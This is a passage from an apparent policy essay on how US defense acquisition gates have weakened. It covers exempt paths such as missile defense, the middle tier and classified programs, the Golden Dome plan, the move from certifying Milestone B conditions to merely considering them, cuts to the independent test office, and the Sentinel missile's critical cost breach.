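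The incentive to approve such plans is strongest when money is tight, because a service that gives an honest cost estimate may lose its program to a rival with an optimistic one. McNicol found the highest cost growth among programs that were approved when budgets were tight and lasted until budgets grew. Some of these programs had probably started with too little money and used the later increases to catch up. Others may have added features once they could afford them.

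An optimistic estimate weakens a gate even if it doesn't make the weapon more expensive. An official who approves a $150 million plane at a stated price of $100 million has not really decided whether the plane is worth $150 million. By the time of the breach review, the full price is known, but the program has already had years of spending and the production line is half built. McNicol accepts much of the argument that optimistic estimates don't add to a weapon's cost, since the Pentagon would have had to pay the full price anyway, though he notes that finding the missing money later disrupts other programs.

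Case evidence supports the same conclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2017 study by the research organization RAND compared Air Force programs with extreme cost growth to those with the least. The programs with extreme growth had typically been approved too early at Milestone B and had poor acquisition strategies and program structures. This comparison is open to hindsight bias, because an approval is easier to call premature after costs have risen sharply. But some of the warning signs were specific. In 2003, GAO reported that the Space Based Infrared System High was too immature to enter full development and had relied on overly optimistic assumptions, including about how much existing software it could reuse. This satellite program had four breaches, and the Pentagon recertified it each time the law required.

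## Programs placed outside the gates, 2002-2026

On January 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld issued a memorandum that reorganized US missile defense work under a new Missile Defense Agency, according to POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*. The memorandum also freed the agency from most of the Pentagon's acquisition rules. Shephard Media's *Missile defence acquisition process needs more tweaking, says GAO* notes that by late 2021 the Pentagon had invested more than $174 billion in missile defense since the agency's creation. Yet the agency's programs did not report cost breaches under the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

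An exempt program has no gate to pass, so nobody has to decide formally whether it is ready. Two other exemptions now cover a large amount of spending. One is for programs meant to produce quick results, and the other is for programs the Secretary of Defense considers too secret for the normal rules.

### Missile defense on a deadline

The missile defense exemption began with a December 2001 directive from President George W. Bush, which ordered the Pentagon to have a first missile shield in place by 2004 and improve it afterward. According to Government Executive's *Shield of Dreams* (2005), the directive ruled out a "final fixed missile defense architecture." That made the program hard to review under a milestone system, which measures a program against a plan that officials approve before full development.

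Rumsfeld combined the services' missile defense programs into a single research effort. The agency's director could move money among the programs, set deadlines, and schedule reviews and tests. Military commanders no longer had to write detailed requirements for the weapons. Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002) said the agency was also exempt from reporting on schedules and costs, and that the Pentagon's independent test office would not oversee many of its tests. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, defended the change by saying the old oversight had often involved intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

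In March 2006 GAO found that the agency had fielded its first defenses faster than planned but had delivered fewer of them. It had also gone about $1 billion over a cost goal of $6.7 billion, mainly because it had to maintain equipment already in the field. The overrun would have been larger if the agency had not put off some work. Flight tests had slipped, so interceptors were in place before the agency could verify how well the system performed.

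Schriever had taken the same gamble in the 1950s, with some of the same problems. Defense Daily reported in 2012 that, according to GAO, a design problem had appeared in a new interceptor already in production. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion.

The later Redesigned Kill Vehicle program was meant to improve the part of the interceptor that strikes an incoming warhead. Its costs more than tripled before the Pentagon canceled it. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*, experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned about its performance, and the agency and its contractors had not adequately addressed the risks. The cancellation shows the Pentagon can stop an exempt program, but a non-exempt major program would have faced a breach review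 long before its unit cost tripled.

The exemption alone does not explain these problems. Hitting a missile in flight is very hard, and the F-35 and Future Combat Systems ran into similar trouble while subject to the gates. More clearly, the exemption limited what outsiders could check. DefenceTalk's *Missile Defense* explains that Congress has required GAO to assess the agency every year since 2002, which preserved some public scrutiny. In 2010, though, GAO was still recommending that the agency set cost baselines and tell Congress when costs departed from them. Without a stable baseline, auditors could report that a program was in trouble but could not easily show how far it had departed from what was originally promised.

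In 2020 the Pentagon withdrew part of the Missile Defense Agency's exemption. GAO reported that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment now decides whether major missile defense programs may move from one phase of development to the next. For the previous 18 years, the agency's director had made those decisions while also being responsible for delivering the missile defense system.

### The middle tier

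Congress created a much broader exemption in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. It told the Pentagon to set up an alternative process, now called the middle tier of acquisition, for weapons that the services could prototype or field within two to five years. GAO's *Middle-Tier Defense Acquisitions* (2023) describes the two branches of this process. A rapid prototyping effort has five years to field a prototype that works in realistic conditions and leaves troops with something they can use. A rapid fielding effort uses proven technology and should start production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

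Since neither kind of effort is legally a major program, both skip the statutory reviews at Milestones A, B and C, the cost-breach process, and the regular reports on cost, schedule and performance that major programs send to Congress. The Pentagon also generally exempts them from its normal process for approving military requirements, and it sets no upper limit on their cost. An official starts an effort by signing a memorandum, and each year the service sends the Secretary's office data on the effort's budget, schedule and technology.

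The services have used the path more and more. GAO counted 35 active efforts in 2019 and nearly 100 by April 2022, and there were roughly 110 by February 2026. GAO's June 2025 assessment covered 20 of the largest, worth $44.5 billion, and its 2026 assessment covered 23, worth at least $49 billion. These dollar totals cover only the current efforts, not what the Pentagon will spend if a prototype goes on to full development or production.

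The five-year limit is looser than it looks because it applies to each effort, not to the weapon. A program can run several efforts, or use its five years and then continue on the normal path. The five years can also start late. The Army put its XM30 infantry vehicle on the middle tier in 2018 but did not commit money to it until 2021, so the Pentagon counts the five years from 2021.

Many programs also start before their technology is ready. Pentagon policy closes the path to programs that are mainly developing technology, but does not require a program's technology to be mature. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies. Some were only at readiness level 3 or 4, while GAO generally counts level 7 as mature. Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies. The XM30 identified its critical technologies only seven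 years after it joined the path, and the Army then rated several of them immature.

GAO's findings on five of the larger programs give an idea of the range:

| Program | What happened |
|---|---|
| F-15EX fighter | Began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within 5 years |
| B-52 engine replacement | Moved to the normal path; expects a first capability 14 years after it began |
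| XM30 infantry vehicle | Planned at least 11 years of development before fielding |
| Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile | Delayed its move off the middle tier by at least a year |
| HALO, a Navy anti-ship missile | Ended early without delivering a capability; the Navy later canceled the program |

The 2025 assessment also followed up on programs that had finished their middle-tier efforts. None of the seven that began with technology at levels 3 to 5 had gone directly into production or rapid fielding. Prototyping programs that moved to the normal path at the start of full development expected to need another five years on average, for a total of ten. Major programs that have delivered a first capability took about 11 years. The comparison is rough, since the weapons differ and some of the major programs also began on the middle tier. The ten-year total is also only a plan,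 and such plans usually slip, so these programs may save very little time.

Programs that move back to the normal path do not regain the missing oversight right away. The B-52 engine program and a Space Force radar program had both left the middle tier by the time of GAO's 2025 assessment, but a year later neither had supplied an official cost estimate since the move. Until a program has one, officials have little to measure cost growth against.

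Cost growth is also hard to police during the middle-tier effort. The estimate for the Air Force's E-7A radar plane prototypes rose by $884 million, or 33 percent, between GAO's 2024 and 2025 assessments. The same growth in a major program's unit cost would have been a critical breach and triggered a review, but the E-7A effort faced no such review. GAO's 2023 report found that the services were giving the under secretary inaccurate data on middle-tier programs, which weakened the only office in a position to compare them all. In a report on missile-warning satellites, GAO (2026) recommended that the Space Development Agency assess the readiness of new technologies, prepare a reliable cost estimate and require cost data in new contracts. An official at Milestone B would normally expect the readiness assessment and the cost estimate before approving a program.

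### Programs too secret to count

The definition of a major program in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* leaves out any "highly sensitive classified program (as determined by the Secretary of Defense)." It gives no test of what makes a program highly sensitive and does not require the Secretary to get anyone's agreement. Ordinary secrecy does not exclude a program, and the Navy's E-130J communications plane counts as a major program even though the date it will enter service is classified.

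Nobody outside the government can say how many programs the exclusion covers. GAO leaves classified programs out of its $2.4 trillion total and describes them as a substantial part of the services' spending.

Congress has restored some reporting piecemeal. It once named three secret programs and ordered regular cost reports on them that the law would not otherwise have required. One of these programs was the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, better known as the A-12, whose overruns still came to light late.

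The defense authorization act of December 2024 requires a service's acquisition chief to report to the defense committees whenever the unit cost of a highly sensitive classified program crosses one of the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds. The report must explain the increase, list the program's milestones and describe what the service is doing about the cost. A critical breach triggers the same procedures as it would for any major program.

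The new rule closes much of the gap on cost, but only once a program has entered full development or an equivalent phase. It does not extend the milestone rules to secret programs, so no law requires an official to consider the Milestone B factors before a secret program reaches that phase. It also covers only programs that would be major if they were not secret. A secret program on the rapid prototyping path would not count as major even if it were not secret, so by the wording of the law it seems to fall outside the new rule entirely. A classified AI project could easily take that path.

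### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States, draws on all three exemptions. The Senate confirmed General Michael Guetlein to run it on July 17, 2025. Sherman (2025) reported in *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary* that he answers directly to Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, bypassing the usual chain of command. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, Guetlein said the Defense Secretary delegated a "whole list of authorities" to him. These let him draw resources from across the military.

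The Pentagon's 2026 memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* creates a similar job for drones. The manager is the milestone decision authority for designated programs, although the Secretary or deputy secretary can reassign the decision. If Guetlein's list of authorities includes the same power, he can approve the next phase of programs that he also has to deliver. That would bring back the arrangement that the Pentagon ended for the Missile Defense Agency in 2020.

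Some of the work that contributes to the shield is outside the normal rules anyway. Several sets of missile-tracking satellites, which such a shield would need, are middle-tier programs. In March 2025 the Missile Defense Agency put a broad range of traditional and nontraditional contracting powers under one arrangement, according to Sherman (2025), *Pentagon unveils broad acquisition framework in prelude to Golden Dome launch*. Guetlein has also defended keeping some details secret, according to SpaceNews' *Guetlein defends Golden Dome secrecy, says industry is well informed despite criticism*. Any part of the program that the Secretary judged highly sensitive would also fall outside the definition of a major program.

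The Pentagon presents this freedom as a reason the program is promising. *Pentagon casts Golden Dome as model for faster, risk-tolerant defense buying* (Erwin, 2026) reports that Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, told investors in February 2026 that the Pentagon was deliberately using the program to test new ways of buying weapons. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), Holmes describes the main challenge as joining many space systems into one defense at an affordable price. Guetlein likewise says the technology exists and the difficulty is integrating it. But OCX, the GPS ground system, also failed at integration, so a program like Golden Dome needs a decision point after combined tests more than most programs do.

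In return for this freedom, Congress has mostly kept the right to receive reports. It gets GAO's yearly review of the Missile Defense Agency and, since the 2024 act, reports of cost growth in highly classified programs that have reached full development. Neither requirement makes Golden Dome wait for a successful test. Congress's main leverage is funding. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Guetlein warned that uncertainty about the Pentagon's request for $350 billion through a special budget bill could slow the program.

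### The case for exempt paths

Defenders of these paths point out that the normal one takes more than a decade to deliver a typical weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier with an imperfect weapon may be safer than a soldier still waiting for a thoroughly reviewed one. That month, the Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promised to remove "bureaucracy and reporting burden" from the middle tier to speed it up further.

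The F-15EX is their best example. The Air Force began the program on the middle tier in September 2019 and declared the fighter ready for initial use in July 2024, after receiving eight aircraft and the equipment to support them. There is also some evidence that prototyping matures technology. Of ten middle-tier programs with critical technologies that GAO reviewed in both 2024 and 2025, six reported that all of those technologies were now mature. Even HALO could count in the path's favor, because ending a missile program at the prototype stage costs much less than ending it after production has begun.

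Eric Lofgren, who writes the blog Acquisition Talk, worried in 2022 that the wrong kind of oversight would destroy these advantages, writing that the middle tier was "under serious threat unless oversight can think differently." *GAO finds several barriers to oversight of DOD's accelerated acquisition pathways* (Decker, 2023) reported that lawmakers were pressing for more guardrails at the time. The danger is real, because requiring another document after every failure will eventually make the fast path as slow as the regular one.

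GAO accepts the goal of speed but disputes how the Pentagon is pursuing it. The F-15EX was quick because it was based on a fighter that American companies were already building for foreign buyers, so little development remained. Programs that began with unproven technology have mostly taken as long as it usually takes to develop such technology. GAO therefore wants the Pentagon to require mature technology at the start of a middle-tier program, or to develop the immature parts separately and add them later. It also recommends delivering a basic version first, but 14 of the 23 large middle-tier programs had no plan to do so.

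The Pentagon agreed to the requirement for mature technology. If it follows through, the middle tier will have one small gate, where officials can check whether a program's technology is mature before most of the money is spent. This would probably speed programs up more than removing further paperwork would, and GAO is not asking the Pentagon to bring back the full set of milestone documents.

### Whether strict gates drive programs away

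If managers can choose between a strict path and a lenient one, making the strict path stricter could send more programs down the lenient one. The growth of the middle tier fits this idea, as does a warning from the staff of the Pentagon's test office. They told GAO that the services could use the middle tier and similar paths to sidestep legally required operational and live-fire testing, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts. However, its staff were describing a risk and did not name a program that had switched paths to avoid a test.

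GAO's 2026 assessment covers 75 major programs and 23 middle-tier efforts that are generally expensive enough to qualify as major. If all 23 would otherwise have taken the normal path, the exemption has removed nearly a quarter of these large programs from the gates. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 23 might never have started without a quicker path.

GAO concluded that the most expensive of these programs have largely used the middle tier to develop immature technology, work that programs on the normal path do between Milestones A and B. A program that does this work on the middle tier and then moves to the normal path has avoided Milestone A, and it reaches the next gate after years of spending, with a contractor already at work. The exemption therefore seems to replace the early gates more than the late ones, although refusing a program costs least at the early gates.

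It is harder to show that strict gates caused programs to be placed outside them. Rumsfeld exempted missile defense to meet a presidential deadline, not in response to any recent tightening of the gates. The middle tier kept growing while the normal path became easier, as more decisions went to the services and the Milestone B certification ended after December 2024. The two paths are also becoming more alike. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Pentagon has begun to abolish the joint requirements process that middle-tier programs were allowed to skip. The best test would be to compare similar programs before and after a gate became stricter, but no study appears to have done this. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a lenient path will attract large programs whether or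 not the strict one changes.

One remedy would be to tie some duties to a program's cost so that they apply on every path. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider requiring middle-tier programs to report cost overruns. Congress has already required such reports from highly classified programs in full development. A similar rule for the middle tier would leave its faster procedures in place.

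## Delegated decisions and the end of certification, 2015-2026

From 2015 on, Congress and the Pentagon also relaxed the reviews for programs that still had to pass them. Congress first moved most milestone decisions from the Secretary's office to the military services. In December 2024 it dropped the certification that an official had to sign at Milestone B. A year later it wrote into law a new kind of executive to run a group of related programs and make many of the decisions about them. The reformers made a serious case that the old reviews took years and did not seem to make programs much better.

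### Two years of paperwork

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed the managers of 24 major programs that had recently reached Milestone B or C. On average, the managers had needed more than two years to complete the information required for the review. There were up to 49 requirements, and documenting them took 5,600 staff days, or about what 24 people can do in a year, not counting the time of the officials who read the documents. Nine programs also counted their briefings before Milestone B and averaged 55 each over about a year and a half.

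Reviewing the documents took about as long as writing them. An Air Force acquisition strategy could pass through 56 offices at eight levels, and some offices saw it more than once. Officials at each level reviewed it in turn and could raise new questions after the previous level was satisfied. One Navy program's engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as staff asked for additions, although the senior official for systems engineering had asked for plans with limited, specific information. The program managers thought the reviews added high value to only 10 percent of the documents.

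Waivers were also hard to get. An F-22 upgrade program asked for waivers from 17 requirements and got two. Some officials told GAO that it was often easier to write a document than to get permission to skip it.

GAO saw no significant improvement in programs' results as oversight grew. Some secret programs with a short chain of command got through the milestone process in about two months. Companies such as Honda and Motorola Solutions took a few weeks to a few months to decide whether a product should move to its next phase. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* adds that a new weapon can take more than a decade to arrive, and by then the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. If so, a slow review can harm soldiers even when it reaches the right decision.

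This is a strong case against the paperwork but a weaker one against the gates. GAO's sample was not representative, and many of the officials rating the reviews were themselves under review. Officials higher up in the services mostly agreed with them, though one of the three service acquisition chiefs found staff reviews helpful. The officials surveyed gave low ratings to plans for preventing corrosion and numbering parts, and high ratings to the acquisition strategy and to information about technology, cost and testing. Two years of preparation need not delay a program by two years, since engineers can keep working while the program office writes. The survey did not show how much sooner any weapon would have arrived with fewer documents.

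The comparison with companies has limits too. GAO pointed out that a company's managers suffer if a product fails in the market, so they have reason to raise problems early. Weapon programs take 10 to 15 years, their managers change often, and overruns bring no market penalty, so the Pentagon needs reviews to supply some of that discipline. GAO recommended cutting low-value documents and testing a shorter process, but added that "change does not mean weakening oversight."

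The Pentagon's first acquisition directive, issued in 1971, was seven pages long and called for few layers of authority and little formal reporting. It was part of David Packard's reforms, and McNicol found that average cost growth fell by about half after them. The best evidence that reviews and related policies helped therefore comes from a period with little paperwork. Reformers can fairly cite this, but Packard demanded more proof that the technology worked even as he shortened the documents.

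### Moving the decision to the services

In December 2014 the under secretary for acquisition held the milestone decision for 38 of the 78 major programs. The services held it for the other 40, most of which were already in production. The under secretary had asked the services to suggest programs whose milestone decisions could move to a lower level. They had suggested 18, and in September 2014 the under secretary handed over five.

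Congress then changed the default. Under a law of November 2015, the service's acquisition chief decides for any major program that reached Milestone A after October 1, 2016. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense choose someone else on five grounds:

- the program meets a need that several services share;
- a defense agency would manage it best;
- it has had a significant or critical cost breach;
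- it is critical to a major interagency or technology effort, or has significant foreign partners;
- another official would get better results on cost, schedule and performance.

The last ground could cover almost any program, but the law makes central control awkward to keep. A service secretary can ask for the decision back, and the Secretary of Defense must answer within 180 days and report to Congress if the answer is no. After a cost breach, a service can regain the decision only in exceptional circumstances. A service that lets a program's costs grow too far may therefore lose authority over its milestones, which gives it some reason to control costs.

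Elmer Staats raised the obvious objection in the 1970s, that a service is unlikely to judge its own programs objectively. The service asks for the weapon, competes with the other services for the money, and then decides whether the weapon is ready. McNicol's work suggests that this matters most when budgets are tight, because a service can then lose its program by giving an honest estimate. An official in the Secretary's office has less to lose by insisting on the honest figure.

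But the Secretary's office was not especially strict either. It oversaw the F-35, and by McNicol's count it initiated only somewhat more cancellations than the services did. The services can cancel their own programs, as the Navy's secretary did with the Constellation frigate, and their conflict of interest probably affects when they do so more than whether they ever do. It is too early to measure the effect of the 2016 change. Programs have recently taken more than 12 years on average to deliver anything, so one that began in 2016 would typically not deliver until about 2029.

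### From "certified" to "considered"

At Milestone B, the law of December 2024 replaced the certification that a program met a list of conditions with a confirmation that fifteen factors "were considered." The current text and amendment notes in the U.S. Code show what else Congress removed:

| | Before December 2024 | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the official signs | A certification and written determinations that conditions are met | A record that the listed factors "were considered" |
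| If a condition is not met | Refuse approval or sign a waiver | May approve without a waiver |
| Delegation | Official may not delegate the certification or waiver | No such ban |
| Budget documents | Must flag a program approved under a waiver | No flag |
| Notice to Congress | Summary report with contents set by law | Written record of the decision within 15 days |
| If the program later changes | Official may withdraw the certification or approval | Official may rescind the approval |

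Future Combat Systems would have needed a waiver under the 2006 law, but it would not need one now. The current list still includes the factor that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment," but an official only has to consider that factor, not certify that it has been met. The official could read that 42 of the program's 52 critical technologies had not reached that point, record having considered the matter, and approve the program the same day.

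The waiver disappeared because the former conditions for Milestone B approval became factors that an official only has to consider. The official can now approve a program that falls short on one of them without a waiver, so the number of waivers will fall to zero even if programs arrive in worse shape than before.

Before approving a program, the official must still "ensure" that the information about it is sufficient to justify full development, that there are sound plans for reaching production, and that trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance have made it affordable. The service's secretary and military chief must agree to those trade-offs. This is more than a duty to think about affordability, and an official who knew that most of a program's technology was unproven might hesitate to call the information sufficient. But the official who wants to make the decision also judges what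 counts as "sufficient," "sound" and "affordable."

Independent cost estimates seem to have lost some of their force. Officials once needed the cost assessment director's agreement to approve a program, but that agreement is now only part of one factor they consider. Read literally, the law would allow an official to approve a program over the director's objection as long as the official had considered it. This change is worrying because McNicol traced most cost growth to unrealistic assumptions that officials had accepted at Milestone B.

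The new law requires the record to confirm that the official considered the factors, but not to give the finding on each one or the reason for accepting a bad finding. A supporter of the law could answer that the old one tempted officials to certify borderline programs to avoid the trouble of a waiver. An official who only has to consider the evidence can admit that a radar works poorly and explain why the program should go ahead anyway. That would be a better record than a false certification, but the law makes the explanation optional.

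Any of the defense committees can still request the basis for a decision and the supporting documents, and the official must keep those records. But a committee has to know there is something worth asking about, whereas Congress used to get a reminder through the budget flag without having to ask. Rescinding an approval is also optional, and that choice belongs to the official who makes the milestone decision.

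Congress rewrote the Milestone A law in the same way. The official used to make a written determination and now confirms having considered seven factors, the last of which is anything else the official thinks relevant. Congress also dropped the requirement that the service's secretary and chief agree to the early trade-offs. A lighter test is easier to defend at Milestone A because an error there wastes less money than one at Milestone B, but rejecting a program also costs the least at that point.

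One certification survived. In each regular cost report to Congress, the service's secretary and military chief must still certify that a major program's requirements are stable and its funding is adequate. The certification informs Congress, but no approval depends on it.

### Decisions by the people who run the programs

On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the next round of changes, in a memorandum and an accompanying strategy. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026) says the memorandum made speed of delivery the Pentagon's "organizing principle." A draft obtained by Breaking Defense (2025) described the aim as placing accountable decision makers "as close as possible to program execution."

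Those decision makers are the portfolio acquisition executives. Each runs a group of related programs, such as artillery and missiles, and replaces one or more of the program executive officers who used to supervise program managers. According to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), the law firm Covington's account of the memorandum, they can structure programs and decide on cost, schedule and performance, with speed as the priority. They can also set up councils with the power to trade away a weapon's requirements and waive technical standards not required by law. They still report to their service's acquisition chief, but they are solely accountable for the results.

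The Pentagon's strategy also has these executives directly supervise many of the people who might object, including specialists in contracting, testing and systems engineering. Engineers who can withhold technical approval become accountable to the program's leaders and are expected to help reduce the testing needed for certification. The strategy attributes delays and overruns to an excess of such engineers, some without enough expertise. Some may have caused needless delay, but an engineer who reports to the executive responsible for the delivery date will find it harder to hold up that delivery. The A-12 program showed how easily such pressure can keep bad news from senior officials.

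In July 2026 the Air Force gave these executives milestone decisions as well. Before December 2024 this would have been difficult, because the official at Milestone B could not delegate the certification. AFACPO lists three exceptions: programs of special interest to the service's acquisition chief, major programs whose milestones the Pentagon's top acquisition official decides, and programs under a separate manager for critical major weapons. These exceptions probably cover many of the most important programs. For the rest, the official who decides whether a program is ready is also responsible for delivering it.

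Supporters see this as the main advantage, because nobody is clearly to blame when a plan reviewed by 56 offices fails, while a single executive cannot hide behind the process. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an essay by people who helped shape the reforms, argues that executives will be able to move money among programs and deliver "the 85% solution" now instead of a perfect one years later. The strategy would also keep managers in their jobs long enough to see how their decisions turned out. That addresses a weakness, because an executive who leaves after three years has little reason to fear a failure in the tenth.

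Portfolios might even lead to more cancellations. A manager whose only program is canceled has nothing left to manage, but an executive with twelve can cancel the worst and spend the money on the others. In a separate 2015 report, GAO criticized the Pentagon for reviewing weapons one at a time rather than as a group of investments. *Ensuring Readiness Through Acquisition & Sustainment Reform*, from AIAA, the main American society of aerospace engineers, describes the new executives as having "broad termination authority."

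This seems the best argument for the reform, but it works only if executives can keep the money they save and stopping a bad program counts as success. The strategy promises more freedom to move funds, though Congress has long resisted giving it. It also proposes bonuses for managers who take risks that turn out well. An executive who stops a program has no delivery to show for it, and it is hard to prove that the program would have failed. The reform could make executives more willing to judge programs critically or more eager to promote them, and there are no results yet to show which.

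### What Congress kept and dropped

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed on December 18, 2025 (Thompson Hine, 2026), put the portfolio executives into law. It also ended the joint council's validation of each service's requirements (Senate Armed Services Committee, *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*), so a service now faces one fewer outside check before it starts a program.

The earlier Senate bill would have repealed or amended more than 100 provisions of law, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. War on the Rocks reported that the final act left out dozens of repeals, along with stronger government rights to technical data and a right for the military to repair its own equipment. The failed repeals matter for the gates because Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to cut program documents to the minimum required by law, and that order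 cannot remove requirements that Congress kept in law.

The data and repair provisions might have made refusal easier. A service that owns the designs for its equipment can keep an old system running or hire another company to repair it, so it depends less on the next contract. The Space Force could cancel its new GPS control system partly because the old one still worked.

Most of the legal grounds for taking milestone decisions away from a service's acquisition chief suggest a need for someone with a wider view or more distance from the program. But a Pentagon memorandum of June 29, 2026, relied on the broadest ground, better results, to give milestone decisions on drones and their AI software to the manager who directs their development. The same manager sets the safety certification standards, oversees operational tests, decides when a system is ready for mass production and may halt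 the fielding of any system. Within 120 days of appointment, the manager must prepare "criteria and milestones for production gates."

A manager with that much authority could stop a dangerous drone quickly, but would also write, run and grade the test while under orders to deliver fast. The Deputy Secretary of Defense provides some supervision by receiving monthly progress reports and chairing a board that advises the manager. The memorandum excludes current major programs, so for now the arrangement mainly covers smaller systems.

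### Starting from an empty list

The Pentagon had already made it easier to avoid paperwork. Managers like those of the F-22 upgrade used to start with the full list of documents and seek permission to drop some. Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), a manager instead "tailors in" documents required by Pentagon rules but not by law, choosing which to include with the approval of the official who makes the milestone decisions. That official also sets the timing and scope of reviews to suit the program's complexity, risk and urgency.

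This puts the burden on whoever wants more information, which is a sensible answer to GAO's complaints about corrosion plans. The instruction's main safeguard is its rule against waiving legal requirements unless the law allows it, but that rule protects only what the law requires. Congress rewrote the milestone laws in December 2024, so the rule now protects less than it did when the instruction appeared.

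The written procedures have not kept up with these changes. Hegseth's memorandum gave the Pentagon 150 days, until early April 2026, to update its acquisition instructions. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows a change to the general instruction on April 8, 2026, but its latest entry for the instruction that covers Milestones A, B and C dates from November 2021. According to the strategy, a separate memorandum would revise the milestone reviews to reduce their number, the briefings before them and the number of people attending. The three milestones remain for now, although the law behind two of them requires much less.

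### A smaller test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation exists so that someone outside the military services also judges their weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous government staff.

In its November strategy, the Pentagon defends the cuts as a return to the office's statutory purpose. It wants fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who test weapons. The office would concentrate on the most critical programs, while the services would take back test oversight for most of the others. The Pentagon also promises more money for test ranges, equipment and simulations.

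Better test ranges would help reduce delays, since a missing simulator held up the F-35's full-rate decision for years. A service and an outside office also probably duplicate some work when both watch the same test. But there is little evidence that independent testers cause most delays. The office's own 2014 study, though from an interested party, found that tests in delayed programs had exposed performance problems far more often than the testing itself had gone wrong. Reducing oversight would not fix those problems, and fewer people might learn of them.

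The cut also comes as the office has more to watch. The middle tier has grown, and the office oversees only a small share of its programs. A smaller staff can cover fewer programs or cover each less thoroughly, and either would make it harder to catch another failure like the Army's Sergeant York gun.

The test cuts also remove a possible check on the portfolio executives. When an executive both supervises a program's testers and approves its milestones, an independent office could still report the program's problems. If the service oversees the tests as well, those problems may never be reported outside the service. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, however, the 2026 act bars the Pentagon from cutting the cyber assessment teams that support operational testing until the Secretary provides data to justify the decision.

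## The Sentinel missile's critical breach, 2020-2026

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. The program received Milestone B approval in September 2020 and lost it in July 2024, after a critical cost breach. As of December 5, 2026, the program had not regained approval, but its contractor had kept developing the missile and construction had begun.

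### What officials knew in 2020

The Air Force originally planned to refurbish its 450 Minuteman silos in five states for Sentinel. Northrop Grumman won the development contract, which F.E. Warren Air Force Base, a missile base in Wyoming, lists at $13.3 billion.

The weak part of the plan was the ground segment, meaning the silos, launch centers and cables. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024), William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, said that the ground segment had not reached the standard of a preliminary design review at Milestone B, and that officials had known too little about it to estimate its cost well. LaPlante was speaking with hindsight, but a reviewer could have seen in 2020 that the design was unfinished. The law at the time required the official approving Milestone B to certify, after a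 preliminary design review, that the program was highly likely to accomplish its mission. LaPlante did not say whether the official had waived that condition or had judged that the program as a whole met it.

The problem came to light because LaPlante approved a new strategy that moved the design, construction and testing of the ground segment earlier in the program. Engineers then found that the segment would have to be bigger than planned. The Air Force later concluded that some of its original assumptions "weren't particularly valid," according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). Seven months before the breach, *Next-gen nuclear missile rollout slips on supply chain, software woes* (Losey, 2023) also reported staff shortages, supply problems and software difficulties in the program.

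Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said in July 2024 that all the cost growth was still a forecast. The Pentagon therefore learned of the overrun before production began, so an active production line cannot be the reason Sentinel survived its review.

### The review and its result

The Air Force notified Congress of the breach on January 18, 2024. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)* cited an overrun of at least 37 percent, or at least $30 billion, and a delay of at least two years.

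LaPlante decided on behalf of the Secretary of Defense whether to certify the program. In May, while the review was still under way, he told senators that the country needed land-based nuclear missiles "Nunn-McCurdy or not," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LaPlante*. In a longer version of the quotation, published by the Air & Space Forces Association, an Air Force advocacy group, he added that certification was "not a guarantee." In June, Defense One (2024) described certification as all but certain because the Air Force had already publicly committed to the program.

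LaPlante certified Sentinel on July 8 and withdrew its Milestone B approval. The estimated cost had risen 81 percent, to $140.9 billion in 2020 dollars, and he expected a delay of several years. The cost per missile, including a share of development and the ground facilities, had risen from $118 million to $214 million. The total excludes the new nuclear warhead, which another agency expected to cost $15.9 billion (Liang, 2024, *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*).

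Liang reports that the original design would have cost $160 billion, 106 percent over the baseline. During the review, officials cut that estimate by about $19 billion, mainly by choosing smaller, simpler launch facilities and a shorter changeover from Minuteman.

### The reasoning behind the five certifications

The Pentagon did not publish a report on the review, so most of the known reasoning comes from officials' public statements.

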